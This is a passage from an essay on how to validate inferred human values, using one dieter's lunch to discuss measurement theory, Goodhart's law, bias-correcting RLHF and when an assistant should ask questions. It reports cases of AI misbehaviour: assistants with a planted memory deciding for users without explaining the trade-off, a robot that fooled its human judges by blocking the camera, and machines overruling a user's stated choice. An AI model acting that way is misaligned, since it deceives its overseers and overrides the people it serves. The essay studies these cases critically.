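The interpreters agree with one another exactly as well as before, but their ratings of wanting to diet hardly correlate with the other two measures of it, the diary and the choices. Their ratings correlate well with both measures of wanting to please, so they have been measuring the wrong want. Because the diary and the choices still correlate with each other at 0.55, the error is probably in the interpreters' ratings.

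Something similar, though much milder, happened in an assessment study that Campbell and Fiske analysed, in which people rated themselves and their teammates. People's ratings of their own assertiveness correlated slightly more with their teammates' ratings of their talkativeness (0.48) than with their teammates' ratings of their assertiveness (0.46). The staff also rated everyone, and their ratings agreed best with those of the teammates, which they had been able to see before giving their own.

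This design can miss some errors. A researcher can detect a bias that affects both wants, because it raises the surrounding correlations as well as the bold ones. But if the same bias about dieting affected interpreters, diaries and choices, it would raise only the bold numbers for dieting and look like success. No calculation can rule that out, so the methods must differ in how they could go wrong. The bold numbers would also stay the same if all three methods reversed everybody's wants to diet. And because the table covers 200 people, the interpreters could have misread Ann even if the overall pattern is favourable.

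Low correlations would not prove the interpreters wrong either. According to Campbell and Fiske, it could also be that neither method works, or that the attribute is not a single thing. Perhaps what Ann writes about cake and what she does about it come from different parts of her life, and "wanting to diet" is a loose name for both.

### Can imperfect standards correct one another?

A sceptic will ask who validated the diary, and any answer appeals to another criterion that also needs validating. The philosopher Hasok Chang found the same regress in the history of temperature, and NYU lecture notes on his book *Inventing Temperature* quote his statement of the problem. Observations rely on theories, which are supposed to be justified by observations, and this circle is especially plain in measurement.

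Early thermometers contained different liquids. Makers could set them to give the same readings at the freezing and boiling points of water, but the readings differed in between. When mercury stood at 50 °C, alcohol stood at 44 and water at 26, according to a table in NYU's notes. To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, the makers would already have had to know the temperature. The reading depends on two unknowns, the temperature and the liquid's response to it, much as Ann's behaviour depends on her reward function and her planner.

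In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault made progress with a less demanding test. He varied the construction of each type of thermometer and checked whether instruments of the same type still agreed. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes such agreement as a minimal condition for treating something as a measurable quantity. Air thermometers met this condition better than other types. Regnault had not proved that air expands evenly, and he tested only up to about 340 °C. Scientists had to judge when the agreement was good enough to rely on.

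To measure the higher temperatures of furnaces, the potter Josiah Wedgwood used the shrinkage of pieces of clay, and his figures were far too high. His critics used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. NYU's notes quote Chang's judgement that these were as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that "their main strength was in their agreement with each other". This counts in favour of agreement, but cooling metal and expanding air, unlike Ann's sister and her doctor, have little in common that could make them err together.

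Chang calls the general process epistemic iteration, which The HPS Podcast describes as starting from an imperfect position and using the results to correct it. Something like this already happens with values. People start by believing that dieters mean what they announce. They use that belief to interpret diaries and private choices, and then learn from these that some dieters were only being polite. Regnault's condition would also apply to values. If Ann's diary gives different answers on Mondays and Fridays, or when the instructions are worded differently, researchers can discard it without knowing what she wants.

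The process is harder to apply to values than it was to temperature. Nearly every instrument depends on Ann's understanding of herself or somebody else's understanding of her. Physicists can calculate how much a thermometer warms or cools the water it measures, but nobody can calculate how much a month of writing about cake changes what Ann wants. Thermodynamics also connected temperature to heat and work without depending on any particular liquid, and there is no comparable theory of wants.

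Anders Celsius's original scale had water boiling at 0 and freezing at 100. Reversing it changed only the labels, but reversing Ann's wants would change what she gets for lunch. Comparing methods that all rely on the assumption that people broadly pursue what they want can reveal many errors, but it can't test that assumption. Assigned goals come closest to testing it, because a researcher who hands out goals on cards can watch whether people try to achieve them. Even then, a diner who does the opposite of what her card says may be acting against what she wants, or may have decided to ignore the card.

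## Is an unverified but agreed attribution good enough to act on?

The machine that orders Ann's lunch has to act before anyone has validated an account of what she wants. On the practical reading, it may leave out the cake because nearly everyone interprets her as a dieter, whether or not they are right. In *Reducing Goodhart*, Steiner goes further and denies that a true account exists.

### Comparing interpretations with one another

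According to Goodhart's law, a measure of what people want stops tracking it once somebody optimises the measure. Dolphins rewarded for each piece of rubbish they brought out of a pool learned to tear the rubbish into smaller pieces. The law seems to imply that any machine that learns values will fail. Its estimate of Ann's values will be slightly wrong, and the harder it optimises for that estimate, the more likely it is to reach situations where the estimate and her true values diverge.

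Steiner thinks this argument assumes a target that doesn't exist. Like Armstrong, he holds that even complete knowledge of Ann's brain would not settle what she wants, so we can compare one set of inferred values only with other inferred sets. When a reader objected that people obviously value things, he agreed that they do in the ordinary sense, and denied only that they have a single utility function from which every departure is bad.

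On this view, a machine can still treat people badly. *Goodhart*, the last essay in the series, lists three ways: it can model people in a way they disapprove of, settle disagreements between models in a way they dislike, or push the world into a state where it no longer makes sense to model them as having preferences. The first two depend on meta-preferences, which include people's preferences about how others model them. Ann may want the machine to give more weight to what she says at breakfast than what she reaches for at lunch. She would certainly object to being modelled as always aiming at the worst outcome, and Steiner can reject perverse Ann for that reason without claiming the interpretation is false.

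The machine must infer Ann's meta-preferences from her words and actions, so it needs a model of her before it can learn how she wants to be modelled. If it starts by assuming that she is perverse, it will take her protests as a sign that she likes being modelled that way. Steiner admits that his standard is self-referential but finds this acceptable, because any method has to start from some choice. Even learning the values of human beings, rather than those of the evolution that produced them, is such a choice. He also thinks people may want a machine to reason about them in a particular way "with no deep justification needed". Anyone can compare two models of Ann, even though nobody can look up her true values.

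This is a good argument that some unsupported starting point is unavoidable, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already implied, but it doesn't show that every starting point is good enough. Steiner acknowledges that where a machine ends up depends on where it starts, and that a machine with a bad model of people may interpret their reactions as confirmation of that model. If it withholds the cake and Ann complains, for example, it may conclude that her complaint only expresses her craving. The circle is harmless only if the first model is good enough for the machine to recognise an objection.

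One reader objected that Steiner had shown only that a good description of someone's values is hard to find, and that Goodhart's law, which already causes plenty of trouble when there are true values, would cause even more if there were none. Steiner replied that he was mainly opposing taking a utility function for granted, and that the hard question was how to describe misalignment without one. Another reader thought it was enough for people to have coherent preferences within each environment, such as preferring apples in the ancestral environment and crisps in the modern one. Steiner replied that people lack coherent preferences even within a single environment.

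Steiner also credits Armstrong with the ideas that human preferences are under-defined and that people may settle them in whatever way seems good. Steiner doesn't use utility functions, but according to a commenter on *Goodhart*, Armstrong thinks the process has to end in one, because an agent that maximises a utility function has no reason to revise its own aims.

### When the situation is new

Suppose a machine has ten models of Ann's tastes and is deciding whether to order her an extraordinary new dish. Nine of the models rate it 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it 1,000. A machine that gave each model a one-in-ten chance of being the true one would order the dish, because the average rating is 101.8. Steiner, who uses an example like this, thinks the machine should give more weight to the pessimistic models or count disagreement as a reason not to order. He argues that this makes sense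 only if no model is the true one. That seems too strong, because somebody who believes in true values could also distrust a model that rates a dish 1,000 out of 10.

Ordinary meals rarely raise the problem, since sensible models of Ann agree about most of them. But a capable machine could offer her something no dieter has had before, such as a pill that permanently removes the pleasure of sweet things. Ann might welcome the pill if she is a lapsed dieter, but it would take away something she values if the cake was a deliberate treat. Her sister and her doctor could therefore disagree about the pill even if they agreed about every lunch she has ever eaten.

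Their disagreement would at least be a warning. Their agreement would be less reassuring than it is at lunch, because both might be applying a habit learned from ordinary meals. Steiner advises keeping the world within the range where people's preferences are well defined. A commenter on *Goodhart* objected that sometimes every option is outside that range, because the future differs from the past, especially if people want AI to invent new technologies. The objection is serious. The machine can decline to offer Ann the pill, but once a shop sells it, refusing it is also a choice that no dieter has faced before.

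### Whose readings count?

A majority can be right about most people and wrong about the same few every time. The surrogates, for example, would probably have been wrong about the five stroke patients who refused the drug. Anyone acting on agreement therefore has to decide whose interpretations count.

*Positive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for AI that supports human flourishing, asks who has the standing to define flourishing. It names individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as candidates without choosing among them. The answer depends on how the readings of Ann's values will be used. If they are evidence about Ann, each should count according to how reliable the interpreter is, and her doctor's reading might deserve more weight than her own. If they are used to justify acting on her, it matters more who has to live with the result. Ann eats the lunch, so she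 has a claim to the last word even if she is a poor judge of her own motives.

Many people seem to want to make the final decision themselves. In a survey reported in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 per cent of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence its users, often because they wanted it to "leave the decision to the human". The remaining 82 per cent did not necessarily favour such influence.

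A veto over what the machine does could protect Ann without requiring anyone to believe that she is right about herself. But she can't veto an interpretation she doesn't know about. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers planted a preference in the stored memory of several AI assistants, then gave them 20 scenarios in which a user faced a choice. With a neutral memory, the assistants almost never told the user what to choose without explaining the trade-off. With the planted preference, DeepSeek did so in 95 per cent of its answers, Gemini in 80 and GLM in 38, while two other models stayed at 5 per cent or below. Because the belief responsible was in the memory, users would not have seen why the assistant had decided for them. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which describes a system that infers people's motivations, suggests letting users edit the actions it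 proposes. That would help Ann only if the machine also showed her the interpretation behind its proposal.

A veto also raises the question of which decision should count if Ann changes her mind. At breakfast she may tell the machine to ignore any request for cake at lunch. If it then refuses her the cake, it is respecting her preference about how to model her, but she may withdraw that preference at lunch. A rule such as requiring a day's notice for changes would settle what the machine does, but not whether the morning or the lunchtime request was closer to what she wanted.

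### Overruling a stated choice

Suppose that Ann has made no such arrangement, asks for cake, and the machine refuses because most people would call her request a mistake. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, build a milder version of this into the training of language models. Developers commonly have people choose between pairs of answers and infer a reward r for each answer, on the assumption that people are noisily rational:

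P(a person prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r₁ − r₂)))

The parameter β says how reliably people choose the answer with the higher reward, and developers usually give it the same value for every choice. Horter and colleagues have a language model estimate the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced a particular choice, and then set

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. If k were 10 and θ were 0.5, a choice with D = 0.1 would get a β of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 would get 0.02. The second choice would stay in the data but hardly count.

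They tested the method on psychology questions with a known better answer, and simulated biased people by marking the worse answer as preferred three times out of four. Before this training, the model gave the better answer 42.4 per cent of the time. Training on these labels in the usual way reduced that to 1.8 per cent, while training with the adjusted β raised it to 67.6 per cent.

Horter and colleagues concede that "we run the risk of paternalism" when a language model determines the truth despite explicit feedback. They reply that they reinterpret people only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally, and that an AI system should not pass those biases on to its users. They also cite their earlier study, in which people sometimes preferred a machine to follow the intention behind an instruction rather than its literal wording.

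The defence works for some of their questions. For example, one bias they cover leads people to judge that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. Nothing comparable shows that Ann shouldn't have cake. As with anchoring, experiments can measure an effect on people's choices without showing which choice expresses what those people want. The test also used simulated labels, so it shows that the method can recover an answer key, but it didn't involve anyone's actual wishes.

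The method also needed some of that key. On the larger of the two sets of questions, the judging model sometimes got the direction of a bias backwards. Horter and colleagues corrected this with 20 labelled examples for each bias, but nobody has that many for Ann's lapses. Where the judge still did little better than chance after this correction, the method improved the trained model by at most one percentage point.

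If the machine suspects a mistake about the facts, it can tell Ann and let her decide. When it suspects a mistake about what she wants, refusing is harder to justify. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well assistants support human agency, deducts eight points when an assistant makes an important decision for the user and two when its advice rests on unfounded assumptions.

### Three policies for one lunch

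Ann has announced a diet and now asks the machine for cake. It can follow the majority of interpreters, who think she would be lapsing, and withhold the cake. It can give her the cake. Or it can keep both interpretations open and ask whether she wants cake despite the diet.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for when a machine should act and when it should first ask the user a question. Under this rule, the machine should ask if the value of the question exceeds the burden on the user. That value is the expected result of acting after hearing the answer, minus the expected result of acting now. The rule accounts for how uncertain the machine is, how much a mistake would matter and how much effort an answer requires.

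The table applies it to Ann with invented costs. In every row, the majority is 80 per cent likely to be right, asking Ann costs 1, and her answer is always correct.

| Situation | Cost of refusing cake she wants | Cost of serving cake she doesn't want | Follow the majority | Follow her statement | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary lunch | 2 | 2 | **0.4** | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Ann hates being overruled | 10 | 1 | 2.0 | **0.8** | 1.0 |
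| The order covers a whole month | 20 | 20 | 4.0 | 16.0 | **1.0** |

The last three columns give expected losses, with the lowest in bold. At an ordinary lunch, following the majority has an expected loss of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which is lower than that of asking a question. In the second row, the machine should serve the cake although Ann is probably lapsing, because a wrong refusal would be ten times as bad as an unwanted slice. Refusing her would be better than serving her only if the majority were right more than 91 per cent of the time.

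The third row matters most in practice because asking has the lowest expected loss whenever the majority's chance of being right is between 5 and 95 per cent. The machine therefore doesn't need to know exactly how reliable the agreement is, which nobody has measured. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) makes the same general prediction about people, that uncertainty should lead them to ask questions mostly when mistakes would have serious consequences.

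If Ann's answer were also wrong 10 per cent of the time, the expected loss from asking about the month would be 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3, which is still better than following the majority. At 20 per cent it would be 5, which is worse. She might well answer wrongly if her family were listening. Someone who agrees with Steiner that there is no true answer can treat the 80 per cent as the weight the machine gives to one interpretation, but then has to explain why that interpretation deserves so much weight.

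Tests suggest that such rules are efficient. In *Value of Information*, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, report that a similar method satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences in simulated household tasks. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. But the users were language models that had been told what they wanted, so the results show when to question somebody who knows the answer. They may not apply to Ann, who may not know whether she wants to keep to her diet.

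Questions also use up attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that depend on the same person, so a question about one leaves her less time for the others. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues find that asking often brings no benefit if the user can easily correct the machine afterwards, as Ann could by sending the cake back.

Whether an unverified but agreed attribution is good enough to act on depends on whether people correct it when it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. If Ann eats the salad without complaint, the machine's attribution may be correct, or she may not have thought it worth the trouble to object.

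### Accepted and accurate

A procedure for interpreting people is legitimate here if the people it affects accept it. Ann might agree that the machine should follow her family's judgment whenever she can't be reached. It would then be fair for the machine to order salad on their advice, even if she wanted cake that day. A machine that secretly read her diary might interpret her more accurately than her family does, but she could still reasonably object.

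People can accept a procedure they have misunderstood, so their acceptance doesn't guarantee that it is accurate. Acceptance is still a tempting substitute for accuracy because researchers can measure it by asking people, without first establishing what those people want. *Goodhart* describes an experiment in which people trained a robot to pick up a ball by judging its attempts on camera. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the ball, and people approved because it looked as if it had grasped the ball.
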